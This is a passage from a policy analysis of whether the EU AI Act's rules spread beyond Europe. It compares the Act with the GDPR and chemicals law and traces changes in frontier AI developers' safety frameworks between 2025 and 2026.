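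A developer can easily limit who receives a report, for example by sending its model report to Brussels and nothing to Ottawa. Writing the report for only one regulator is a harder choice. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a compliance team that must choose between a package for Europe alone and one that other regulators could also use. It proposes a standard summary stating which version of the model the evaluators tested, how much access they had, how they drew out its abilities and which hazards they covered. An official in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge whether the tests were good enough without ordering new ones. If the AI Office accepts reports in any form, each country may design its own template, and the same team could end up preparing five packages.

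A common format would lower the cost of using European paperwork elsewhere, but someone outside Europe would still have to ask for the report. Christoph expects the approach to work best in countries that import AI, since countries hoping to build their own AI industry may prefer to develop their own evaluators, even at a higher cost. Documentation for customers spreads more easily. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that once a company has written it for Europeans, some customers elsewhere will appreciate it and few will object.

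### Two forecasts from 2022

Two forecasts applied this kind of reasoning to the draft AI Act in 2022 and reached different main conclusions. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published the more sceptical one, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, in June. Engler expected the rules on AI in physical products, such as medical devices and industrial machinery, to change production around the world, because using one production line saves money. But Engler doubted that the EU would write those rules alone. Foreign manufacturers already sold such products in Europe and would lobby over the details, and the European bodies that draft technical standards work closely with international ones, where other governments have influence.

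For most other software, Engler expected much less, since "code is far more flexible than a 'conveyor belt'". LinkedIn was an exception because its job recommendations draw on one connected network of users, so it would struggle to separate a European version. By contrast, a firm that screens job applications for employers already builds many models for different jobs, languages and places, and can apply the EU's rules to the European ones only. Such a firm might still keep records everywhere, because record-keeping costs little once the system exists. Human oversight and careful data cleaning cost money for every model, so Engler thought many companies would skip them outside Europe.

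Siegmann and Anderljung's August forecast was more optimistic. They estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market, which multinational companies dominated, and they expected the EU to regulate earlier and more strictly than the United States. They thought a Brussels effect was likely for medical devices, whose makers tend to sell one product worldwide because repeating safety studies is expensive. They thought it was plausible for software that manages workers, but unlikely for credit scoring and most government uses, where suppliers already work country by country.

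Siegmann and Anderljung placed general-purpose models in between. They judged a Brussels effect likely for some of these models, depending on whether the final law covered them, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether compliance required developers to split off a separate EU version early in development. They also thought contracts could produce the effect. A firm building a hiring tool on someone else's model might be unable to meet its own EU duties unless the model's developer had first met certain requirements, and the firm could pay the developer to meet them.

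The most instructive difference between the two forecasts is about chatbot notices. Engler predicted that most websites would show them to everyone, because adding a line of text is trivial. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure, because showing the line only to Europeans is trivial too. In the terms used above, S and L are both close to zero, so even a rule that is easy to follow may not spread, and a small matter such as the company's reputation can decide the result.

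In the November debate, Anderljung wondered whether he and Engler agreed on the substance and only summarised it differently. They largely did agree. Both expected EU rules to influence products and connected platforms, and to have less influence where software was already local. Engler treated part of their remaining disagreement as a question of definition, namely whether a rule that American manufacturers helped to shape still counts as a Brussels effect. They also disagreed about regulating general-purpose models themselves. According to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's record, Engler called a proposal from EU governments "deeply confused" and wanted the law to focus on risky uses, while Anderljung thought the proposal was moving in the right direction.

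Both forecasts predate the rules that now matter most to frontier developers. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not mention general-purpose systems, and the amendments under discussion in 2022 would mainly have extended some high-risk requirements to them. The separate category for general-purpose models came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to Crum. Neither forecast therefore covered safety frameworks or the theft of model weights, and their success or failure on medical devices would be weak evidence about either topic.

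Crum, writing in 2025 after the law was final, sided with the sceptics on divisibility. Crum argued that AI applications work like plug-ins, so customers can swap one model for another and suppliers can easily adapt their products to different markets, especially when the AI is part of a car or a medical device. The medical example is doubtful, since both 2022 forecasts gave good reasons why manufacturers prefer a single version. The argument is stronger for ordinary software, but it applies to applications rather than the models they run on. If a firm builds a different hiring tool for each of the EU's 27 countries on one general-purpose model, the company that trained the model must still evaluate and protect it.

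## How do AI rules differ from privacy and product rules?

Siegmann and Anderljung had no AI law in force to study in 2022, so they looked for lessons in older EU rules on data privacy, product liability and product safety. Privacy is the most useful comparison because researchers have measured what happened outside Europe after the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. Chemicals are a good second case because they fit Bradford's theory better than websites do.

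### How far the GDPR spread

By March 2025, 172 countries had a data privacy law, according to the legal scholar Greenleaf (2025) in *172 countries with data privacy laws*. Most of those laws are older than the GDPR. Sweden passed the first in 1973, and 120 countries had one by 2017, according to *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey updated the IAPP's list after new laws in late 2024, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*. Their total of 144 is lower than Greenleaf's and only 24 more than the IAPP's figure for 2017.

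Countries have passed new data privacy laws at a rate of 5.4 a year since 2020, compared with an average of 3.3 since 1973. But the GDPR's influence is easier to see where a country rewrote an old law, and Greenleaf (2025) concluded in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that such revisions now matter more than first-time laws. In December 2024, Albania's parliament replaced a 2008 law with one that states its alignment with the GDPR, according to the think tank CEPA. Albania had a special reason to align because it wants to join the EU. Brazil had no prospect of joining, but Crum notes that the GDPR still inspired its 2020 law.

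CEPA suggests that governments copied the GDPR partly because they shared Europe's concerns and partly to keep data flowing to and from Europe. Greenleaf argues in *EU AI Act* that the GDPR became so influential abroad because legislatures copied it, rather than because of the market forces in Bradford's theory.

### What companies did in 2018

Four days before the GDPR took effect, Microsoft (2018) announced that it would extend the law's main rights to all its consumer customers worldwide. These rights let customers see the data Microsoft had collected about them, correct it, delete it or take it elsewhere. More than 1,600 of the company's engineers had worked on GDPR projects. Extending these rights worldwide is a clear de facto effect, since the company named the law and copied its list of rights. However, Microsoft had been calling for an American privacy law since 2005, so it may have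 wanted something similar anyway.

Facebook had just changed its contracts in the opposite direction. Until then, every user outside the United States and Canada had a contract with Facebook's Irish company, so the GDPR would have protected almost 1.9 billion people. The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR* (2018) reported that the company would keep its 370 million European users there and move about 1.5 billion others to its American company. Facebook said it applied "the same privacy protections everywhere", but the people it moved could no longer complain to the Irish regulator or go to an Irish court. Microsoft's LinkedIn moved its non-European users to an American contract in the same month that Microsoft made its promise.

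A company can therefore give everyone the same settings and still confine its legal accountability to Europe. Users elsewhere then have the protection only as long as the company chooses to offer it.

### What researchers measured

Announcements by famous companies are a poor guide to what everyone else did. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. It used an archive that loads each homepage about twice a month and records which outside servers the page contacts, for example to show an advert or count visitors. Each contact can pass on information about the visitor.

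They sorted the sites by the location of their owner and audience. The GDPR applies to three of the four combinations. It doesn't apply to a Canadian site with Canadian readers, so a change there would suggest a Brussels effect. The last two columns give the immediate change when the law took effect.

| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
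|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Non-EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU | Non-EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

Sites beyond the law's reach cut back only slightly. On average they contacted about 15 outside domains, so a 2.2% fall is roughly a third of one domain. By November 2018 these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the law. Their use of cookies, the small files that let a tracker recognise a returning visitor, also went back to its old level. Cookie use fell again that autumn in all four groups, possibly because Apple and Mozilla had released browsers that blocked many tracking cookies.

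Peukert and colleagues avoid strong causal claims because the GDPR affected so much of the web that they had no good comparison group. The last row also may not be a Brussels effect. In 2018 many companies outside the EU didn't know whether the GDPR applied to them, and some may have removed trackers in case it did, rather than choosing to follow it where it didn't apply. The change also came mostly from less popular sites. Frontier developers have more in common with the companies behind the most popular sites, where the study found no clear fall.

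Studies of privacy policies disagree about how many companies extended GDPR rights to Americans. In *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter (2022) tracked the policies of 693 websites every week for almost two years. Many American services rewrote their policies because of the GDPR, but only a small minority adopted GDPR-compliant policies worldwide. Most of those that updated their policies took steps to limit at least some of the new protections to Europeans. In a summary on ProMarket, Frankenreiter concluded that online services generally find it cheap to treat users differently by country.

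NYU Law's *Catching Spills* (2024) describes a study by Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler that seems to contradict this. Of the 177 firms they examined, 75% used the same policy for European and American users. The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things, since a single policy can cover both continents and still reserve certain rights for Europeans. An identical policy can also fall short of the GDPR in both places.

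Davis and Marotta-Wurgler found that firms were more likely to extend the terms that cost little to follow, as the cost model predicts. But the strongest predictor was whether the firm had an office in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggested that Americans take the GDPR more seriously when their European colleagues keep telling them it matters. If so, the same may be true of AI rules, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in the EU.

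More recent measurements suggest that most of the protection against tracking stayed in Europe. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026), which received funding from Google, compared visits from ten countries to popular websites. The same globally popular sites made 50.5% fewer tracker connections, on average, when the visitor was in Germany or Spain. Of 420 such sites, 119 showed a cookie banner in all ten countries, 97 showed none in any of them, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues see a moderate Brussels effect in the banners, but call EU law mainly a "Brussels shield" that protects people in the EU and does little for others.

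Website operators can use other companies' tools for this. In almost a quarter of the visits, the page contacted a location service belonging to OneTrust, which sells consent management software. Bradford had warned that technology might let companies offer different versions of products that once had to be uniform, and this has happened on the web.

Copying the law didn't guarantee the same protection. South Korea requires opt-in consent, as the EU does, but only 1.8% of the sites popular there had a consent banner, while 75.9% contacted at least one tracker. Yu and colleagues attribute much of the gap between countries to enforcement. By March 2026, European regulators had issued 833 fines, worth about €3 billion, to companies that processed data without a sufficient legal basis.

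*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI developers' privacy policies use GDPR terminology, but only the French company Mistral refers explicitly to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence about the AI Act's influence, because companies are unlikely to discuss safety duties in a privacy policy and those duties had applied for three months at most.

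### Chemicals

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007. Companies that make or import a tonne or more of a substance in the EU each year must register it and supply data on its hazards. The EU can restrict or ban the most dangerous substances, and a specialist agency in Helsinki manages the system. American law at the time largely left the government to show that a chemical already in use was dangerous.

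Many foreign producers had too much business in Europe to leave, and for some, like Dow Chemical, one production process was cheaper than two. Anderljung made the same point about carmakers and California's emission limits in a 2022 debate recorded by Stiftung Neue Verantwortung.

Frankenreiter complains that most of the evidence for such effects is anecdotal, and this applies to the Dow example. Dow's choice shows that the effect can happen, but not how many other firms kept two processes. The iPhone is a firmer example of a product rule that changed goods sold elsewhere, because anyone can check the charging socket on a phone sold outside the EU.

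Still, there is good reason to expect product rules to spread further than privacy rules. A website operator can check where each visitor is and change what the site does accordingly, but a solvent maker can't change the contents of a drum to suit whoever opens it once it has left the factory.

### One factory, many customers

Companies can serve every market with a frontier model from one training run, much as they can sell one chemical formula worldwide, but most deliver the model online, so they can vary the service by market as they would a website. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger than it was for privacy wherever a rule changes the model itself.

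But most customers use the model through the developer's servers, where a filter can apply in one country and not another. For anything a developer can add on those servers, the privacy record is the better guide, and it suggests that many companies will treat countries differently if doing so saves them money.

AI could have a counterpart to Facebook's change of contracts. A developer might run the tests EU law requires on a model it sells everywhere, while EU law holds it accountable only for the European market. If the developer later stopped selling in Europe, EU law would no longer prevent it from dropping the tests.

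### Few suppliers, and hardly any European ones

Europe has a large chemical industry, so the EU can exclude a foreign producer and often buy from a European one instead. It has far less choice in AI. In 2024, American companies produced 40 large foundation models, Chinese companies 15 and EU companies three, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a commentary critical of the law.

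The AI Office can supervise a handful of frontier developers more closely than any regulator can supervise hundreds of thousands of websites. But because so few of these developers are European, the EU has a harder time threatening the foreign ones. If the AI Office took a leading American model off the market, European firms that had built their products on it would suffer immediately, and the developer would know that. The EU also has fewer domestic developers that have paid to comply and want their foreign rivals to face the same costs.

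Crum expects the AI market to be less concentrated than social media or search, partly because efficient models such as DeepSeek's have cast doubt on the advantage of size. That would make it easier for Europeans to do without any particular supplier, but they would be just as dependent on foreign suppliers if they replaced an American model with a Chinese one. To try to create an alternative, the European Commission selected a consortium called EUROPA in June 2026 to build an open-source frontier model (techieray, 2026).

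The EU also has little influence over developers that earn little there. In the cost model, a small European profit makes leaving more attractive, and a Chinese company that sells mostly at home may earn almost no profit in Europe. The same was true of some carmakers and websites, but one more website with too many trackers does little additional harm. It matters more in AI because a single developer outside the system could release a dangerous model.

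Large fines can make leaving even more attractive. Under the GDPR, they can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act's equivalent for general-purpose models is €15 million or 3%. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and an annual EU profit of €100 million could therefore be fined up to €300 million, or three years of its EU profit. It might decide that staying in the EU isn't worth the risk, whereas a company with ten times that EU profit would probably stay and comply.

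### Harm before any sale

Europeans who use AI, like those who buy chemicals or use the internet, are unlikely to move abroad to escape EU law. But with AI, the danger may come from something that isn't sold in Europe.

An AI model could harm people in the EU even if its developer keeps it on its own servers, whereas a chemical that stays in Texas is unlikely to. A thief could steal the model's weights, an employee could misuse it, or the company could lose control of it while using it for research. The EU's main threat is to exclude a product from its market, which has no force against a model the company doesn't plan to sell there. The GDPR applies more widely, since it also covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU without selling them anything.

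The most serious weakness of a market-based rule for frontier AI is probably that a developer can keep its strongest model for internal use and sell Europeans a weaker one. It then has much less reason to apply European standards to the stronger model. How far the AI Act covers work before release is legally disputed, but the commercial incentive to comply is clearly strongest when a developer expects to launch in Europe.

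### Models that nobody can recall

Regulators can order a dangerous chemical withdrawn from sale, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can quickly change it or switch it off. Neither remedy works for open-weight models, because anyone can copy the published weights, remove the safeguards with further training and share the result. If the AI Office discovers a serious danger six months after release, the developer can take down its own download page and warn people, but existing copies inside and outside the EU will keep working.

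For AI models that anyone can download, how far EU rules spread depends on when they apply. Rules that apply before release spread easily, since everyone downloads the same file. Rules that require the developer to correct or withdraw a model after release will achieve little in Europe or abroad.

A developer can also avoid the EU market without keeping its model out of the EU. Suppose a company in Shenzhen publishes a model's weights under a licence that bars Europeans, and sells nothing in Europe. It has no European sales to lose, so it has no commercial reason to follow EU rules. Someone in Milan can still get a copy of the model from a third party, whereas Europeans lose access to a hosted model when its developer leaves Europe. Regulators could act against a European business that built the model into a product, but not easily against a criminal running it on a private machine.

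Open weights also put pressure on developers who comply. If customers in Brazil can download a capable model with few restrictions, a hosted model that refuses more requests because of EU rules will lose business there. In the cost model, that lost business raises L, the profit a company gives up by applying a European rule worldwide, and makes a separate European version more attractive.

EUROPA's model could have the opposite effect. If it is good enough to attract users outside Europe, they will download a model built to comply with EU law, although they could remove its safeguards too.

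### Rules without fixed content

The charger law specifies a socket, and chemicals law restricts named substances. The GDPR is vaguer, but together with the EU's older cookie rules it requires some specific things, such as consent before tracking. The duties for systemic-risk AI models are mostly procedures, and each developer sets its own limits on acceptable risk. As Crum argues, this makes the duties hard for other governments to copy. It also makes it hard to say what a company has adopted when it follows them worldwide.

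The GDPR's history is a reason not to make too much of this uncertainty, because websites reacted to that law even though it was also unsettled in 2018. Peukert and colleagues point out that companies couldn't tell how regulators would calculate fines or when a foreign website counted as targeting Europeans. The uncertainty may even have made some websites more careful.

Crum argues more convincingly that privacy regulators could build on established law, while AI carries risks that nobody knows how to estimate. A regulator can count the trackers on a web page, but judging whether a model would give real help to someone building a weapon takes expertise held largely by the developers. The AI Office therefore depends on the companies it supervises.

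Open-ended duties do help the de facto effect in one way, because a developer can fit them to its existing procedures and apply them everywhere at little extra cost. But a rule that is easy to extend for this reason may not have changed much about what the developer does. Crum adds that AI companies have their own reason to want regulation, because a government's backing helps customers trust their products, but the government doesn't have to be European.

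The technical content of AI rules is harder to settle because AI changes quickly. A limit on lead remains useful because lead doesn't change, but developers may replace a generation of AI models before a committee agrees how to test it. The EU has already run into delays with its rules for high-risk systems, which depend on formal standards. The European Parliament backed new starting dates of December 2027 and August 2028 to leave time for guidance and standards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The law firm King & Spalding considers the need for such an extension a structural flaw.

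The postponement doesn't cover general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice handles change better because developers have to keep revising their own tests and reports. A company or government abroad can't adopt such a system just once, as it could a socket standard. It would have to keep following the EU's interpretation, and might prefer to develop its own. Privacy law offers a small example of the mutual borrowing that Crum expects. California and several other American states recognise a browser signal that tells websites not to sell or share a visitor's data, and Yu and colleagues note that the EU is moving towards such signals too.

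### The missing pressure on governments

Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection. Governments that want their companies to receive European data freely therefore have a reason to bring their laws closer to the GDPR. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for transfers to the United States because American law did not protect Europeans' data to an essentially equivalent standard.

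The AI Act sets conditions for the model and its developer, regardless of the law in the developer's home country. A company from a country with no AI law can sell in the EU if it meets those conditions. This considerably weakens the analogy with the GDPR, because much of the GDPR's success abroad came from legislatures passing similar laws.

Measured against Bradford's five conditions, frontier AI does worse than chemicals on most counts, but better than privacy on divisibility.

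| Condition | Chemicals | Privacy | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large market | Met: many foreign producers had too much business to leave | Met: Facebook alone had 370 million European users | Met for developers with large European sales, but not for those with few |
| Regulatory capacity | Strong: a specialist agency and compulsory hazard data | Strong: hundreds of fines | Uncertain: the AI Office depends on developers' expertise |
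| Strict rules | Strict: companies must supply the safety data | Strict: consent before tracking | Strict about procedure, with no common limit on risk |
| Target that can't move away | Met: buyers stay in the EU | Met: users stay in the EU | Met for users, but not for internal use or open-weight models from abroad |
| Hard to split between markets | Often: a second production process is expensive | Seldom: websites can check each visitor's location | Hard for the model itself, easy for filters on a hosted model |

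## Have frontier developers changed their practice outside Europe?

The leading developers were already doing much of what the Code of Practice sets out when it appeared in July 2025. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework the same year, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

Later that month, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework, name the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have published such a policy, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The policies share several elements that are also in the Code: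 thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, and safeguards for released models.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025. The Code probably doesn't explain most of the increase, because the companies at the Seoul summit had promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, five months before the Code was final.

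A developer's safety framework therefore fails the second test for a Brussels effect if it predates the Code. Evidence of European influence has to come from something developers added later.

### Where there was room to improve

The early frameworks left much room for improvement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

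The gap between best and typical practice was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. The Code requires signatories to divide up responsibility for risks, so governance is one place where its influence should be visible.

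These scores measure companies' public promises. A company may do more or less than it promises, and since 2025 signatories have had to give the AI Office a fuller framework that outsiders can't see.

### Manipulation as a tracer

Most changes after July 2025 have at least two possible legal causes, because California passed its own frontier AI law that year. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Many of its requirements overlap with the Code's.

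The EU's Code and California's law differ on manipulation. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must examine. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's or user's control. It has no category for manipulation. If a developer adds manipulation to its framework after the Code was published, the EU is therefore a more likely cause than California.

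### xAI

xAI is the clearest case because it rewrote its framework twice within a year.

xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the Code's safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Signing had little visible effect at first. The framework that xAI (2025) issued three weeks later had two major categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control.

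xAI (2025) released the next version of its framework two days before California's law took effect. The company stated in it that the framework complied with that law, and copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote. It kept the same two categories.

The third version took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the AI Office could begin enforcing the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. This time xAI (2026) listed the same four main risks as the Code and credited the Code in two footnotes. It also promised to proceed with a model's development, "making available on the market" or use only if the risks were acceptable. The quoted phrase comes from EU product law, and an American company would be unlikely to choose it for itself. Nothing in the risk section limits it to models or users in Europe.

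On paper, xAI's change to its framework passes all three tests. The change applies to models that xAI offers everywhere, it came after the Code, and xAI named the Code as its source.

The change in practice may be small. xAI names the four risks but describes how it addresses only three of them, omitting manipulation. It also dropped the only two numerical limits it had published. In the December version, xAI said it would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and lied in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Neither limit was very demanding, particularly the second, but an outsider could have checked whether a model met them. The June version refers to "risk tiers" but doesn't give the thresholds between them. The AI Office may have received details that xAI no longer publishes.

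Security is a more promising sign. In December, xAI said its protections were sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker. By June it had promised a documented "Security Goal", the Code's own term, that also covers insiders and state-backed attackers. Security is hard to confine to one region, so people everywhere would benefit if xAI kept this promise. But xAI may have had reasons besides the Code to improve its security, since its model weights are among its most valuable property.

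### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is both the framework that California requires and the public summary of the one that OpenAI gives the AI Office. In places it combines the two sets of rules. For example, it defines loss of control partly as an inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, which follows the Code, and partly as a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, which follows California's law.

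This document also covers manipulation. In *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, Marchetti mentions critics' complaint that OpenAI had quietly removed that risk from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI thus dropped the risk voluntarily, then included it again in a document it wrote to satisfy regulators. This is about as close as the published evidence comes to showing what the Code changed.

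But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". For the other three risks, it estimates how likely and severe the harm would be and defines three tiers of capability. It has no tiers yet for manipulation, and it argues that watching for influence campaigns after release works better than testing the model beforehand. That may well be right, but it means the new category has added little to what OpenAI does before a launch.

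Some of OpenAI's other promises apply only to models that are subject to the AI Act. It will update its report on such a model if its reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold, and it will consider every six months whether its most capable models need an update. OpenAI sells most of its models both in Europe and elsewhere, and a new assessment of a model is just as informative for users in Canada, so the restriction matters mainly for models that OpenAI keeps out of Europe.

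OpenAI also divides legal responsibility by region. Its Irish company is responsible for complying with the Code, and an American company is responsible for complying with California's law. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". Facebook made a similar division when it changed its contracts in 2018.

OpenAI's own statements do not settle whether EU rules caused the change. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), OpenAI says that it has strengthened its approach "in line with the EU framework", but also that it has for years tested its models extensively before release. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

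### Anthropic

Anthropic keeps the same two kinds of document. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and in December 2025 Anthropic added a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and "other regulatory requirements". It named California throughout the announcement and did not mention the EU. It said much of the framework evolved from practices it had followed for years.

The December announcement listed the risks as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage or loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic's description of the same framework also included harmful manipulation. The thresholds in its voluntary policy still covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated AI research, but not manipulation.

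OpenAI and Anthropic both cover manipulation in the document they keep for regulators but not in the one that states their own priorities. This makes the EU the most likely reason they cover it. It also suggests that the commitment would be one of the first they dropped if the EU stopped asking for it.

A large part of Anthropic's practice doesn't depend on EU rules. The company publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, at least as often as the Code generally requires updates, and outside reviewers can examine them. When Anthropic said it intended to sign the Code, it described transparency, safety and accountability as values it had long championed for frontier AI development. The company has an interest in saying this, but the timing of its practices supports the claim.

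A law can still matter to a company that already does what the law requires. Anthropic argued that California's law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. The same argument applies to the Code, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. If the Code prevents such a retreat, comparing old documents with new ones would not reveal that effect.

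### Google

Google was the first to add manipulation, and it did so in its own framework. Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks* reports that the third version, from 22 September 2025, set a threshold for models that could be misused to manipulate people on a large scale. This was two months after the Code and three months before California's law took effect.

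The same update brought Google's procedure closer to the Code's. Google DeepMind (2025) said it would identify risks systematically, analyse what a model can do, and then decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. The Code prescribes these steps in the same order.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in April 2026. It raised the recommended security for models with dangerous capabilities to protect them against insiders and non-government attackers, the two groups that the Code requires every signatory to plan for. It also added a brief description of how Google assigns responsibility for risks.

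Google's changes closely match the Code, but a footnote on what informed its framework lists work by the British government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and an industry association, and nothing from the EU. Google's researchers may have decided independently that manipulation was dangerous enough to include. The timing and the number of matching changes make some European influence probable, but the evidence is weaker than for xAI, which cited its source.

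Google's framework also covers less than the Code. Under the Code, a developer's decisions about developing, releasing and using a model all depend on whether the risks are acceptable. For models that people could misuse, Google requires its safeguards to pass this test only before outside release, not before its own staff use the model or develop it further. So although the framework is public and applies worldwide, it doesn't show that Google follows the whole European procedure for everything it builds.

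### Meta and the Chinese developers

Meta published a safety framework before the Code existed and updated it on 14 July 2025, the same month it refused to sign the Code. This shows that a company can have a framework without accepting the Code, but it doesn't rule out EU influence, because the AI Act applies to Meta too.

Chinese developers provide a better contrast. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared company policies with the Code and listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was one of the 16 companies that had promised a framework in Seoul.

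Chinese developers do follow rules, but the pressure on them comes from Beijing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Chinese companies are more accountable than Western ones on some points because China has its own requirements for labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, as well as voluntary technical standards.

The one visible sign of EU influence is MiniMax's public summary of its training data, which the AI Act requires. In August 2026, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which auditors could find such a summary. MiniMax wrote it to satisfy EU law, so it is evidence of compliance rather than of a change in practice outside Europe.

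### Copying from one another

The changes came in two waves. Anthropic and xAI published documents for California's law in December 2025. Between April and July 2026, as the AI Office's enforcement powers approached, Google tightened its security recommendations, OpenAI and xAI issued frameworks built around the Code's four risks, and Anthropic added the fourth risk to those it already listed. The EU duties had applied since August 2025, but they seem to have influenced the public documents most when penalties were about to become possible.

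The four decisions were related. xAI's definition of manipulation matches Google's word for word, even though xAI attributes the term to the Code. xAI's explanation of how it weighs the risk that remains after safeguards is identical to the one OpenAI published a month earlier. Developers could also start from *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model framework with the Code's four risks that had been available on METR's website since August 2025.

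Such copying could help EU rules spread. Once one company has paid lawyers to turn the Code into a corporate policy, others can reuse the text at almost no cost, even if they have never dealt with the AI Office. But copying also makes the text weaker evidence of what a company actually does, since a company can copy a paragraph about evaluating risks without running any new evaluations.

The best outside assessment of developers' conduct, which predates the second wave, comes from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who concluded in December 2025 that companies' safety practices were below the standard set by the Code. They found that companies still lacked basics such as independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for action. If developers weren't meeting the Code's standard at all, they can't have been applying it worldwide. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026)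 also observed in the *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn it into law.

### What the training summaries reveal

The AI Act requires developers to publish summaries of their training content, so outsiders can check this duty directly. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, looked for these summaries when enforcement began. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the group found 39 and judged about 20 others to be missing. The group left out older models, whose summaries aren't due yet.

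The researchers graded 38 of the summaries. Most received a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No company had named the websites it collected data from, although the official template asks for the domains. Most companies said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which edition. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers acknowledge that one summary might legally cover both if Sol is based on Luna.

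The grades are preliminary and rest on the group's own reading of the law, which the AI Office may not share. Still, minimal, hard-to-find documents are weak evidence that companies have embraced a new norm. OpenAI's summary, for example, was on a help page about the AI Act, separate from the rest of the model's documentation.

Even a summary that a company publishes reluctantly for Europeans is useful abroad, because anyone can read it on the open web. A novelist in Nairobi has the same access as one in Lisbon, even if the company never decided to extend the benefit beyond Europe. If this counts as a de facto Brussels effect, it is a very limited one, since the novelist in Nairobi gains information but no right to demand a better summary.

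### Citing a law and following it

A much larger survey seems to show a widespread Brussels effect. The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined 2,973 companies worldwide, and 47% of those that cited the AI Act in their governance disclosures were headquartered outside the EU. The foundation called the effect "visible, significant, and concentrated where market incentives to align are strongest", according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*.

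Only 13% of the companies surveyed, or about 390, had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53%, or about 205, cited the AI Act, and 47% of that group, or roughly 96, were foreign companies. These foreign companies made up about 3% of the whole sample, and about a third of them were American. The survey covers businesses in every sector, including banks and healthcare firms, and most of them will never train a frontier model.

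The Act has extraterritorial scope, so a company headquartered outside the EU may still have to follow it. Hajdari explains this later in the article, but begins by saying that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to do so. Many of the American companies in the group have a large European business, so when one of them cites the Act, it may only be describing its obligations in Europe.

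Another reason citing a law is weaker evidence than changing conduct is that a company can mention the AI Act in its annual report to reassure investors without changing its products. The survey found signs of a gap between citing the Act and changing conduct. Only 12.4% of all companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those hadn't worked out how the review would operate. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four checked whether their AI could harm employees' rights.

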